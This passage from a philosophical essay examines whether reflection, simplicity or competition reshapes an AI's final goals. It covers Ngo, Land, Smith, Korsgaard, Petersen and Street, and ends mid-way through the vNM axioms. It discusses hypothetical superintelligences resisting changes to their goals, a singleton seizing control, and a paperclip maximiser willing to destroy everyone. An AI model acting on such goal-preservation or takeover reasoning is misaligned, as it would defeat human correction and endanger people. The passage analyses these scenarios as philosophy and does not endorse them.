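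All this concerns what thinking does to an agent's values, not what the agent would choose. A person's politics may drift over thirty years in a direction they would have hated at twenty. An agent that foresaw such a drift would judge it by its present values and usually try to prevent it, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. Taylor herself expects some resistance to drift. A logical inductor avoids changing its probabilities too often, even for statements that nobody can prove or refute, because traders could profit from the swings.

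The exception is an agent whose goal does not determine what it should do in its new ontology. It has no complete utility function to score the alternatives, so it cannot simply choose to keep its current goal. Something else has to determine which goal it adopts, and that could favour some values over others.

### From many narrow values to a few broad ones

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests in *Value systematization* that agents settle such questions partly by looking for simplicity. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to the history of science, in which Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest example from ethics is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who valued honesty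 for its own sake might, through this process, come to see it as only a means and start lying whenever it is useful.

Scientists weigh a theory's simplicity against how well it fits the data. Ngo argues that agents similarly weigh the simplicity of their values against "conservatism", by which he means keeping the values and goals they already have. The balance varies between people and between parts of life. Many people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals, but hardly anyone tries to systematise their taste in food.

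Which values an AI ends up with can depend heavily on how it trades simplicity against staying close to its old values, as a made-up scoring rule shows. Suppose an AI picks the values with the lowest total of complexity plus departure from its old values, with departure multiplied by a weight for conservatism. It starts with a mixture of curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources, and this mixture takes 100 units of information to describe. It could replace the mixture with a desire for power, which takes 20 units to describe and departs from its old values by 30, or with a desire for some tiny molecular shape, which takes only 5 units but departs by 200.

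| Weight on conservatism | Keep the mixture | Adopt power | Adopt the molecular shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 170 | 1,005 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 21.5 | 15 |

A very conservative agent keeps its values as they are. One that cares moderately about simplicity comes to want power, and one that cares about little else fills the universe with molecular shapes. Ngo doubts that AIs will go that far. He expects early AIs with general intelligence to be more conservative than people, because artificial neural networks have more capacity and data than brains do, and so have less need to simplify.

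Ngo expects some pressure towards simplicity, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that generalise, and developers strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. Training is also somewhat conservative, because it adjusts a network in small steps. Both pressures act on an AI during training, whether or not it approves of them. He also allows that a model might reason about which new values would best systematise its old ones and try to have training instil them, which would be much closer to reflection.

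A commenter objects that if an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simple formula that sums them up, the agent has no reason to start valuing W instead. It might use W as a quick guide, while checking now and then that it was still getting X, Y and Z. Similarly, an agent that loved two people, Alice and Bob, might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everybody.

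Ngo replies that values such as X and Y are usually underdefined. Two moral rules can conflict, and an agent that hasn't systematised them has no procedure for deciding between them. It may not even know what counts as lying. He expects highly capable minds to notice and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

The reply works for vague values but much less well for precise ones. One commenter points out that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then follow whichever feels stronger, rather than freezing. Another suggests that an agent could add exceptions to its rules as conflicts arise, much as chess experts learn finer exceptions to the principles they were taught, which would make its values more complicated. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no conflicting rules to reconcile, so systematisation gives it little reason to change.

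Systematisation largely favours simple goals, whatever they are about, and "more paperclips" is about as simple as goals get. But Ngo adds that a goal is simple only relative to the concepts an agent already uses to understand the world. A superintelligence would have concepts at many levels, from molecules to societies, so a desire to maximise intelligence or power could be quite simple for it. He thinks a desire for human flourishing might be nearly as simple. The values an agent ends up with also depend on the values it starts with. By his account, an AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might systematise these into benevolence towards all agents, while one that values curiosity and resources might come to want power over the world.

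Simplicity can also make values narrower. Suppose an AI has learned to value resources in general, and its developers then train it only in settings where money is the only resource. If money is the simpler concept, the AI may lose the broader value and keep only the desire for money. Ngo calls this "value concretisation". Simplicity could also eliminate an odd value left over after an agent had systematised all the others.

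It is also unclear whether more intelligent agents have simpler goals overall. A more intelligent agent may be able to express any given goal more compactly, but it can also represent goals that a less intelligent one cannot. For example, dogs seem to want more things than single-celled organisms do, and mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people cannot understand.

### The will to think

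The philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Taylor or Ngo, because he thinks that values converge on intelligence. For Omohundro's chess robot, efficiency and survival are means to playing more chess. Land believes that such means are the only real ends. He argues that final values in nature have only ever arisen as exaggerated versions of means, and that intelligence is the means that improves all the others.

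Land replaces Gandhi's pill with one that will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he cannot foresee, because he would need the pill to think those changes through. Land calls the desire to take it the "will to think". He argues that refusing the pill means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to what to do, and that nobody can defend that position by reasoning without relying on the intelligence they distrust.

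The argument does not show that using intelligence means wanting it above everything else. Someone can use a calculator to work out that a better calculator would cost too much. Gandhi may likewise think as carefully as he can about the pill and decide that the risk is too great. He might also decide to take it for reasons other than a love of thinking.

Suppose that he expects to save ten lives if he refuses. If he takes the pill and his values survive, he will save 1,000, but if they don't, he will kill 500 people. By his present values, he should take the pill if the probability p that his values survive satisfies

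1,000p − 500(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must be greater than 0.34. A paperclip maximiser could do the same calculation with paperclips. Both might accept a large risk to their values in order to become more intelligent, and both would be treating intelligence as a means.

A commenter on Taylor's discussion of Land objects that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values, or first study what preserving them would mean. Taylor answers that so much thinking would itself change Gandhi's values in practice. The commenter points out that some people think about the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no objective moral truths, and decide to keep the values they have.

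Land's claim about nature is also a claim about where values come from, which does not determine how they will change. A love of music may have begun as a way of attracting mates or holding groups together, but someone who loves music for its own sake need not care about either. Engineers might also be able to give a machine a goal directly, without waiting for a useful habit to turn into one. Taylor is sympathetic to the will to think as an ideal for people, but she does not consider Land's evolutionary argument strong evidence against the theoretical possibility of a paperclip maximiser.

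Land's final appeal is to competition. If some minds put thinking first and others refuse to, he asks, which will win?

### The price of a thin goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, takes up Land's question and argues that a "thin" goal, such as making paperclips, handicaps its holder in a way that a love of intelligence would not. It allows that intelligent machines may be indifferent to people.

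A paperclip maximiser must reinterpret its goal as its theories change and refuse to become more adaptable. It must also defend itself against rivals, learn enough science and strategy to defeat them, and keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training.

Agents with other goals must do much of this work too. Any agent that wants to win must learn science and defend itself. An agent that values intelligence must also decide what intelligence is as its theories change, and it could pursue endless kinds of mathematics and understanding. If it wants to keep valuing intelligence, it too must refuse some changes to its motives. The paperclip maximiser's handicap is therefore how much more work it must do than an agent that values intelligence. It may still have to do more. Taylor points out that values take less information to specify when they reuse parts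 of an agent's existing mental machinery, and valuing intelligence might well do so.

The size of the handicap also depends on whether the effort of keeping a goal intact grows with the agent. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 10 per cent a year, while its rival's grow by 9.9 per cent because the rival uses some of its resources to keep its goal intact. If they start equal, the first will have about 2.5 times as much as its rival after 1,000 years and about 8,900 times as much after 10,000. But deciding what counts as a paperclip might take roughly the same effort whether an agent controls a planet or a galaxy. In that case, the effort takes up a smaller share of the rival's resources as it grows, and the two agents' growth rates approach each other.

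Yudkowsky's reply about electromagnetism applies here too, since a paperclip maximiser can value intelligence as a means and leave the paperclips until later. The essay accepts this but says that it "does not settle the selection question", which is whether such an agent's motives will hold up under reflection and in situations that nobody foresaw. It is fair to ask for evidence about how minds behave, but the essay offers little evidence that a value placed on intelligence would hold up any better.

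It also doubts that a machine could conquer the world without noticing that its final goal was an accident of its training. One commenter expects the obvious reply to be that the machine will notice and not care. People already know that they love their children because evolution favoured parents who did, and they go on loving them.

A better argument for a handicap concerns successors. An agent that cares exactly what its successors value must check each new design before building it, and work on self-modifying agents shows how difficult that can be. An agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks and expand faster, especially when there is unclaimed territory to seize. This pressure favours agents that are relaxed about their values, not necessarily more intelligent ones. It is also limited, because agents that copy themselves faithfully leave more descendants like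 themselves. The result could be agents that partly protect their values but allow some drift.

Competition can eliminate values without any agent changing its mind. A paperclip maximiser whose values are reflectively stable may still lose to a faster rival. An agent with no rivals, meanwhile, might reason its way out of wanting paperclips. Reflective stability and competitive success can even conflict, since an agent that cares about paperclips may judge that adopting a more competitive goal will produce more of them, as Miller and colleagues' machines do.

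### What evolution favours

The essay's case for intelligence rests largely on an analogy with evolution. A claw or a shell helps an animal in one kind of environment, but intelligence helps in many, so competition across many environments should favour intelligence in the long run. According to the essay, an agent that only fills the universe with copies of one object has stopped improving, and better systems will overrun it.

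A commenter on the essay objects that ants have been very successful because they fit their particular environments. Among machines that can copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful parts from each other, the winners might be vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. The essay's author replies that ants do not compete with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This may be right about ants, but it depends on the contest being for control. If success is measured by number of descendants, as in evolution, ants are doing well.

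The essay's other evidence is human behaviour. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they use birth control, build monasteries and spend their lives on chess. An urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe. The essay concludes that narrow drives broaden when attached to general intelligence, and that there is therefore little reason to expect a machine to keep a narrow one.

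These cases show that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but they are weaker evidence of a pull towards intelligence. People have used their intelligence to make better food and more absorbing entertainment as well as to build particle accelerators. Monks and chess players do not seem to be approaching a common goal. Most of these people also did not choose their values by examining and rejecting an earlier desire for descendants, since few people ever had it as their final goal. Evolution gave people desires for sex, status and company, which had usually led to descendants in the past.

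Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that natural selection gave organisms many different values, each of which does the work of selection in some situation. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out before they can poison it, so its species can adapt without the animal dying. These values often conflict, and Heylighen thinks the conflicts make organisms more adaptable, because fear can override hunger when an animal hears a twig snap. On his account, real intelligence requires many values, and a machine with only one goal would do badly outside a small niche.

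Heylighen supports this with an argument about computation. A chess game has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. No machine could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An agent therefore needs a way to select which possibilities to consider. He argues that values provide it, and that an agent whose intelligence was separated from values would face more possibilities than it could handle.

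Chess programs are a poor example for his conclusion, however. They pursue a single fixed goal, and they play far better than any person by using rough estimates of which positions are promising. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn thousands of rules of thumb about what is worth its attention, and drop any that stopped leading to paperclips. The argument supports Taylor's point about computation, since it shows that no real agent calculates the consequences of everything it might do, but it doesn't show that the agent's rules of thumb must become final goals.

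Heylighen also denies that language models have the drives that Land expects of every intelligence. He argues that organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, whereas language models produce text for people and take their goals from the user's request. If he is right, the drives towards survival and growth come from natural selection, and a machine with a different origin could be highly intelligent without them. Ngo describes agents that move towards a few simple values and Land describes agents that move towards one, whereas Heylighen's agents keep many values that don't form a neat system.

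### Winning once

The essay says the strongest objection to its argument is that a thin goal does not have to win every contest. An AI that wanted paperclips might gain such a lead that it could disable every rival and become a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything. Competition would then stop, along with any selection for better goals.

The essay replies that a singleton still has to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it cannot fully predict, all of which require intelligence. In the comments, its author points to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds and later declined or broke up. But a singleton could become as intelligent as these tasks require while caring only about paperclips. The empires also consisted of people with different aims, many of whom wanted them to fail. No historical ruler could copy himself, so history doesn't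 show whether the parts of a singleton would drift apart in the same way. That depends on how well the singleton could copy its values.

Some commenters think the essay attacks a claim nobody made. One asks who believes that a self-improving machine should be expected to stay bound to a thin goal that emerged in training, since writers on AI safety have long discussed how goals might shift. The commenter adds that even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch in a universe with no competitors, and that it was never supposed to mean that competition would produce every goal equally often.

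This describes the thesis correctly. Supporters of the essay reply that people often use the thesis to claim more than it can prove. They say that when someone suggests a superintelligence would come to want something complex and interesting, others answer "orthogonality" as though it showed that wanting paperclips was just as likely. The essay is a reasonable answer to that habit, though not to Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's more careful statements.

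The essay also says what would count against it. Some of the findings it lists concern reflection:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve the literal goals of their training when their ontologies change.
- Machines that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general desire to keep their options open.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.

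Perfect preservation is a demanding standard, and a model could fall short of it without coming to value intelligence. Its goal might change to something else, such as making staples. To support Land's view over Taylor's, an experiment would have to show that agents with different starting goals drift in the same direction. It would also have to distinguish agents that value intelligence for its own sake from those that seek it as a means, perhaps by giving them a final chance to use up all the resources they had gathered.

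The essay's author would also give up the argument about selection if agents that pursue intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments. Researchers could test this in simulations, although the result would depend on how long the contest lasted and how much each agent gave up to keep its goal. The remaining item on the list is a singleton that locks in a thin goal before selection has time to act. The author concedes that this would make the argument much less comforting, even if the argument were true in the long run.

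## The view that full coherence leads to moral values

Some philosophers claim that anyone who thinks and acts coherently has already taken on certain values, including a concern for other people. This is a bolder claim than Land's view that competition pushes agents towards intelligence, or Ngo's view that a preference for simplicity reshapes agents' goals. If these philosophers are right, a paperclip maximiser that examined itself closely enough would find a fault in its own thinking.

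A desire for paperclips can satisfy the vNM axioms, so these philosophers need a broader kind of coherence, in which the parts of a mind support each other instead of conflicting. Their conclusions depend on which conflicts they count as faults.

### What an ideal agent would want

Hume thought that a final desire cannot be irrational, because desires, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world as being a certain way and so cannot be false. Michael Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, gives the example of a man who tortures a baby for fun. If the man knows what he is doing and wants nothing except fun, Hume has no grounds for calling him irrational, and might even have to call him irrational if he held back.

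Smith hopes to find such grounds in the idea of an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. Toasters are for browning bread, so a toaster that burns it is a bad toaster, whereas no pebble is better at being a pebble than any other. Smith thinks agents are like toasters in this respect. An agent acts on its beliefs to get what it finally desires, so a good agent is good at knowing the world and at realising its desires. He then argues as follows:

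1. An ideal agent has both abilities to the full. It would use them in a wide range of circumstances, including ones in which it wanted different things.
2. If an ideal agent can want anything, as Hume thought, it might want to believe that its missing son is alive. To realise this desire reliably, it must believe this whether or not it is true. To know the world, it must believe it only if it is true.
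3. The conflict would disappear if the agent also had a final desire not to interfere with its own knowledge, strong enough to override the desire to believe. A mind without the conflict is more coherent, so every ideal agent has this second desire.
4. Wanting to deceive oneself tomorrow is as much a defect as wanting to do so now. An ideal agent therefore wants to leave its later self free to know the world, and to make sure that its later self will be able to.
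5. The same applies to realising desires. An agent falls short of the ideal if it sets traps for its later self, or doesn't care whether it will later be able to get what it wants.
6. Limiting these desires to oneself would be arbitrary. An ideal agent therefore wants to help anyone whose knowledge or success depends on what it does, and not to interfere with them.

To turn this into a claim about reasons, Smith adds that something is good relative to an agent if an ideal version of that agent would want it for its own sake. He concludes that everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, since all ideal agents want to do both.

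Much of ordinary morality would follow. Someone who promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays home because he doesn't feel like going has given her a false belief and spoiled her evening. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that she can trust nobody outside the family has damaged her ability to learn about the world and get what she wants.

Smith considers a reply to the third step, in which a follower of Hume says that an ideal agent faces a trade-off and that we should score its knowledge and its success in realising desires separately. Smith answers that a more unified mind would be closer to the ideal. But his extra desire unifies the mind by deciding every conflict in favour of knowledge, and a desire that always decided in favour of comforting beliefs would also end the conflict. He could reply that agents need knowledge to get what they want, but a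 paperclip maximiser already accepts that knowledge is valuable as a means.

The two kinds of value lead to different choices if someone offers the paperclip maximiser a million paperclips to forget the height of a mountain. To maximise expected utility, it should accept unless it has a better use for the fact. If it had Smith's overriding desire, it would refuse. Accepting violates none of the vNM axioms, so an agent that only has to satisfy those axioms can reject the third step.

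The fifth step conflicts with goal preservation. Suppose the paperclip maximiser fears that it will some day want staples instead, and hides its wire so that its later self can't use it. This is sensible by its present values, but Smith would call it less than ideal because the agent is obstructing its later self. His ideal agent has a duty to respect whatever it becomes, at least if its new desires don't threaten anyone's abilities. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to accept that duty unless doing so would lead to more paperclips.

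### From one's later self to other people

The sixth step introduces morality, and Smith defends it with an argument from symmetry. An agent can directly control its present beliefs and desires by thinking, but it can at most influence its future ones, and those of other people, indirectly through its present actions. Smith concludes that an agent's relation to its own later mind is not deeply different from its relation to the minds of others.

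The two relations could differ in ways other than control. A person's later self will normally remember her plans and carry them out, and will benefit from the sacrifices she makes now. An egoist can give these as reasons for treating her later self differently from a stranger.

A paperclip maximiser can accept the symmetry. It cares about its later self because that self will probably make paperclips. It would help a stranger who made them and obstruct a later self who had stopped, so it applies the same test to everyone. The symmetry argument rules out favouring oneself just for being oneself, which is a substantial result against egoists, but it does not require an agent to help those with different goals.

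Critics also question whether these desires would bind anyone even if they were part of ideal agency. According to *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, which defends Smith, Michael Bukoski thinks that Smith's account of reasons cannot give the desires any authority. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* describes David Enoch's more general objection that nobody can derive authoritative rules from the nature of agency alone. An amoral being might be content to be a "shmagent", which thinks and acts much like an agent but lacks the aims that agency requires. It might not care about failing to meet the standards of agency, just as someone who uses an old toaster as a doorstop does not mind that it burns bread.

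In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch allows that Smith's version, if correct, would be better placed to meet such objections than earlier versions. Smith links ideal agency to reasons by claiming that an agent should want what its ideal version would want. But the ideal version has acquired new final desires, so the paperclip maximiser can ask why it should take advice from a version of itself that no longer puts paperclips first.

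### Valuing oneself as a source of value

Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. In her view, it does if they endorse it on reflection. To decide whether to endorse it, they need a principle, which comes from their "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Someone who values being a psychiatrist, for example, has a reason to keep her patients' secrets.

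Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant in holding that a free agent must act on some law that it gives itself. She admits that this does not settle what the law is. If a woman thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests, her law will be an egoist's. If she thinks of herself as a slave to her passions, she will treat each desire as a reason when it comes. Neither has to be moral. Korsgaard therefore needs a further argument:

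1. The things people pursue are not good by themselves. They matter because they matter to someone.
2. People need some practical identity, because without one they would have no reasons and could not act.
3. A person who sees this can ask whether it matters that creatures like her live up to their identities. If she says no, she gives up every reason that those identities gave her.
4. She must therefore value her own humanity, by which Korsgaard means her nature as a being who needs reasons and is the source of them.

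In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard later put the point in terms of what is good for people. On her account, when people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, they express the value they necessarily place on themselves.

It is not obvious that whatever makes things valuable must itself be valuable. A registrar can marry a couple without being married. Korsgaard could reply that the registrar must have authority, and that a person must likewise treat her own choices as having some authority. This seems fair, but a person could treat her choices that way without regarding herself as valuable for her own sake.

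A paperclip maximiser can reject the argument earlier, at its first step. Its utility function counts paperclips, whether or not anyone wants them. If its own body were the only material left, it would turn that into a thousand more paperclips, and the loss of the only being that cared about paperclips would not lower its score. Korsgaard's argument has more force against someone who thinks their projects matter only because they care about them. Such a person would at least need to explain why other people's projects don't matter for the same reason.

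Korsgaard does not think consistency alone can force this person to care about others. She grants that consistency only requires me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, as mine gives me reasons. We could agree about that and remain enemies. To get from this admission to caring about others, she uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, one that only its speaker could understand. On Korsgaard's reading, a word has a meaning only if someone can use it wrongly, and a speaker whose private word applied whenever she felt like using it could never be wrong. She argues that reasons, like meanings, cannot be essentially private.

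Korsgaard's examples come from ordinary life. If someone calls your name in the street, it takes an effort to walk on, and you will probably feel that you owe an explanation. She thinks that when a student asks to see a busy teacher and they agree on three o'clock the next day, they have reasoned together to reach a shared decision. On the egoist's account, each consults private reasons and announces the result, until the results happen to match.

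This argument makes a good case that people can and usually do share reasons, but it does not show that they must. For example, a chess player can understand exactly why her opponent wants to attack on the left without sharing his reason, and use that understanding to stop him.

Korsgaard expects the egoist to object that she has only described a fact about human psychology, and she answers with an argument from Thomas Nagel. Suppose a stranger you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. If you see yourself as one person among others, you must accept that you have the same obligation now.

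Nagel's argument fails for an amoral agent because it relies on resentment, which is a moral attitude. Such an agent would dislike being tormented and would try to prevent it, but it need not think that its tormentor was doing anything wrong. Nearly all people do feel resentment, so Nagel's question can show them that their treatment of strangers is inconsistent with what they demand for themselves. Yudkowsky would not expect more from the argument, since he holds that no argument persuades every possible mind.

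Allan Gibbard objected to Korsgaard with the example of a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen (2016) mentions this example in *Superintelligence as superethical* and looks for another way to get from coherence to ethics.

### Filling in an unfinished goal

Petersen responds to Bostrom's fear that a superintelligence might turn everyone into paperclips. His argument depends on the vagueness of the word "paperclip". It is unclear, for instance, whether a clip counts if it breaks on first use, if it exists only in a computer simulation, or if all the paper and everyone who might want to clip it have been made into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the superintelligence is much less dangerous.

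Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own final goal. This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which must have been the final one all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still lists this dilemma among the philosophical problems for anyone who wants machines to learn human values.

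Petersen answers that overall coherence can serve as the standard. The machine looks for the goals, plans and beliefs that fit together best, and any of them can be revised. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. His example is Scrooge, who comes to value good company over money. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that deciding what it consists of is hard to separate from deciding how to get it.

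Bostrom describes a design in which a machine is uncertain which utility function is right, and Petersen regards it as a form of coherence reasoning. For each action a, the machine considers the worlds w that might result and the utility functions U that might be correct, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(w | a) × Σ P(U | w) × U(w),

where the first sum covers the worlds and the second the utility functions. P(U | w) is the machine's confidence that U is the right function if the world is w.

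Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine can make a million paperclips by destroying everyone, or 300,000 by leaving people alive to use them. Its goal could mean that all paperclips count or that only usable ones do, and it gives the second reading probability q. Destroying everyone has an expected score of 1,000,000 × (1 − q), because none of the paperclips would be usable. Leaving people alive scores 300,000 on either reading. The machine therefore spares people only if q is greater than 0.7.

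A machine's uncertainty about its goal protects people only if the machine also has evidence for the safer reading. In Bostrom's design, a "value criterion" determines what counts as evidence. If the criterion refers to what the designers meant, the machine will learn that people make paperclips to hold paper together. Petersen concedes that nobody knows how to write a suitable criterion. If engineers could write one, the machine's concern for people would come from that criterion.

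Petersen gives another reason to expect the machine to consult its designers. Bostrom suggested that software agents may care little about the survival of any one copy, so it may make more sense to pick out "teleological threads", or chains of activity with a common goal, than separate individuals. Petersen adds that a thread also extends back to the machine's designers. They aimed the machine at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so it should fill in its goal in a way that continues theirs.

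The designer might be a mad scientist who wants to take revenge on her first boss by turning the world into paperclips. Petersen replies that her goals also grew out of other people's, and that the machine will find no sharp line between hers and theirs. So it will have to look for the most coherent way of combining everyone's goals, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

An amoral machine could most easily refuse the backward step. A farmer who wants her daughter to take over the farm has not committed herself to following her own father's wishes about whom to marry. She cares about her successor because of what she wants now. A paperclip maximiser with a settled goal would care about its successors for the same reason, and would have no need to follow its predecessors' wishes.

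Petersen could answer that his machine has no settled goal. His argument is most persuasive here, because an agent with an incomplete utility function needs something to complete it, and its designers' intentions are an obvious place to look. Even so, coherence does not require the machine to give those intentions any weight. It could treat them as facts about what some people want, without sharing those wants. The goals of eight billion people also conflict in many ways, so a machine that aimed only to make its goals fit together could do so much more easily by leaving most of theirs out.

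Petersen allows for an exception that is important in practice. Engineers might specify a simple goal precisely, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, with tolerances for each. A machine with that goal would have few details of it to fill in, and if such a goal could support superintelligence, he says, people would still be in serious trouble. He puts the probability that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He summarises his argument in six steps. If these were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent for all six to have a 30 per cent chance of holding.

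### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Sharon Street defends the opposite view in a 2009 article about "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values but sound reasoning. Her main example is Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Parfit's description, the man does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives. Petersen recounts how Street uses a woman called Hortense to show the problem this causes.

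Street describes Hortense as at war with herself. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the arrangement and try to escape.

To see the conflict, suppose the operation causes 50 units of pain if done on Tuesday without anaesthetic, or 1 unit if done on Wednesday with it. The last two rows describe a man who never gives Tuesday pain any weight, even on Tuesday.

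| | Scored on Monday | Scored on Tuesday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Hortense has the operation on Tuesday | 0 | −50 |
| Hortense has the operation on Wednesday | −1 | −1 |
| The man has the operation on Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| The man has the operation on Wednesday | −1 | −1 |

Petersen takes Hortense's case to show that a strange enough goal can make an agent incoherent. Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, so she fails to preserve them, and one might say that two agents share her body. Petersen is right about Hortense, but the man in the last two rows has equally strange values and no such conflict. He never regrets his choice or plots against himself.

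If Hortense could edit her own mind, reflection would also turn her into someone like him. She never gives weight to pain on future Tuesdays, and she does not want her future Tuesday selves to move operations to days that she cares about, so she would delete their concern about Tuesday pain. Her preferences would then be stable, and further from ordinary prudence than before.

Such a life still sounds unbearable, since the man would be in agony during every operation. So Street imagines that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but he is as calm about it as a Buddhist monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. He can book his operations for Tuesdays, go through them without distress and be glad afterwards that he did.

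Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that this man, whom he calls Indy, no longer has the values that Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that his pain had stopped bothering him. He has an ordinary concern about distress, which he happens not to feel on Tuesdays.

Chappell offers Indy a choice that separates distress from the day of the week. A machine can make him suffer either intensely on Tuesday or moderately on Wednesday. In the first case, it convinces him beforehand that it is Wednesday, so that he doesn't detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man seemed.

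This is a good objection to Street's way of making the man sympathetic, but it does not show that the man who chooses Tuesday is incoherent. He ranks outcomes by the suffering they contain on days other than Tuesday, and he can do so consistently for his whole life. While the machine is running, he will wish he had chosen differently, but only because he has a false belief about what day it is. Chappell relies on the intuition that suffering matters just as much on a Tuesday. The philosopher John Broome would give a more theoretical reason, because he thinks that rationality itself limits which differences people may care about. Both criticisms depend on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the man does not share.

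Unlike the man with the Tuesday operations, who mostly harms himself, Gibbard's Caligula is a counterexample to the view that full coherence leads to moral values. He wants to make others suffer every day, agrees with his later self, and would refuse any change that made him kinder, because he would then cause less suffering. Smith can say that Caligula falls short of ideal agency, and Korsgaard can say that he has failed to value the humanity he shares with his victims. Caligula can understand both criticisms and still find no conflict among his own preferences.

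## Which values do the coherence axioms exclude?

The vNM axioms put no limit on what an agent may want, so Gibbard's Caligula can satisfy all of them. But they do limit how an agent may treat risks, priorities and comparisons. For example, a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat seems to violate one of them. Independence, continuity and transitivity each seem to exclude something that ordinary people value, and completeness raises separate problems.

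### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem for independence in 1967, which Mark Machina later retold as a story about a mother with one treat and two children, here called Maya and Tom. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either.

Write M for "Maya gets the treat" and T for "Tom gets the treat". Because M ~ T, independence requires the mother to stay indifferent when M replaces T inside a lottery:

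{½M, ½T} ~ {½M, ½M}

The lottery on the right gives Maya the treat for certain, so the mother must be indifferent between tossing the coin and handing Maya the treat. No choice of utilities lets her prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because its expected utility is ½u(M) + ½u(T), and an average can't exceed the larger of its two numbers.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give a more serious case, in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should draw lots. This conflicts with a principle called State Dominance, on which two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. The mother's choice has the same structure:

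| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Maya gets the treat | Tom gets the treat |
| Give it to Maya | Maya gets the treat | Maya gets the treat |

The two outcomes in each column are equally good. The toss is fairer only because of how its outcomes combine across the two columns, but State Dominance compares the options one column at a time.

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows that much weaker concerns for fairness also violate independence. Suppose a woman would rather have $8 for herself and $5 for you than $7 each. Now suppose a coin toss will give her $1,000 and you nothing if it lands heads, and she must choose between the same two splits for tails. She might well choose $7 each, because you would do so badly on heads. Independence rules out this switch, since the heads outcome is the same whichever she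 chooses. Fudenberg and Levine examined five leading economic models of fairness and found that none can represent this concern if they are extended to lotteries using expected utility.

Independence excludes a concern for equal chances, but it allows an agent to care about equal outcomes. Fudenberg and Levine describe people who prefer a coin toss that gives either both people a dollar or neither of them to a toss that gives a dollar to just one. An agent has this preference if its utility is 1 when both get a dollar, 0 when neither does and 0.2 when only one does, because the first toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.2. Some economists think a concern for equality should apply to outcomes and not to chances, and Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends the view that lotteries should be judged by their outcomes against Diamond's criticism.

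### Certainty

The French economist Allais found another common violation of independence in 1953. In his problem, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk losing a certain fortune, and then D, because 10 and 11 per cent seem much the same. Preferring A to B means that

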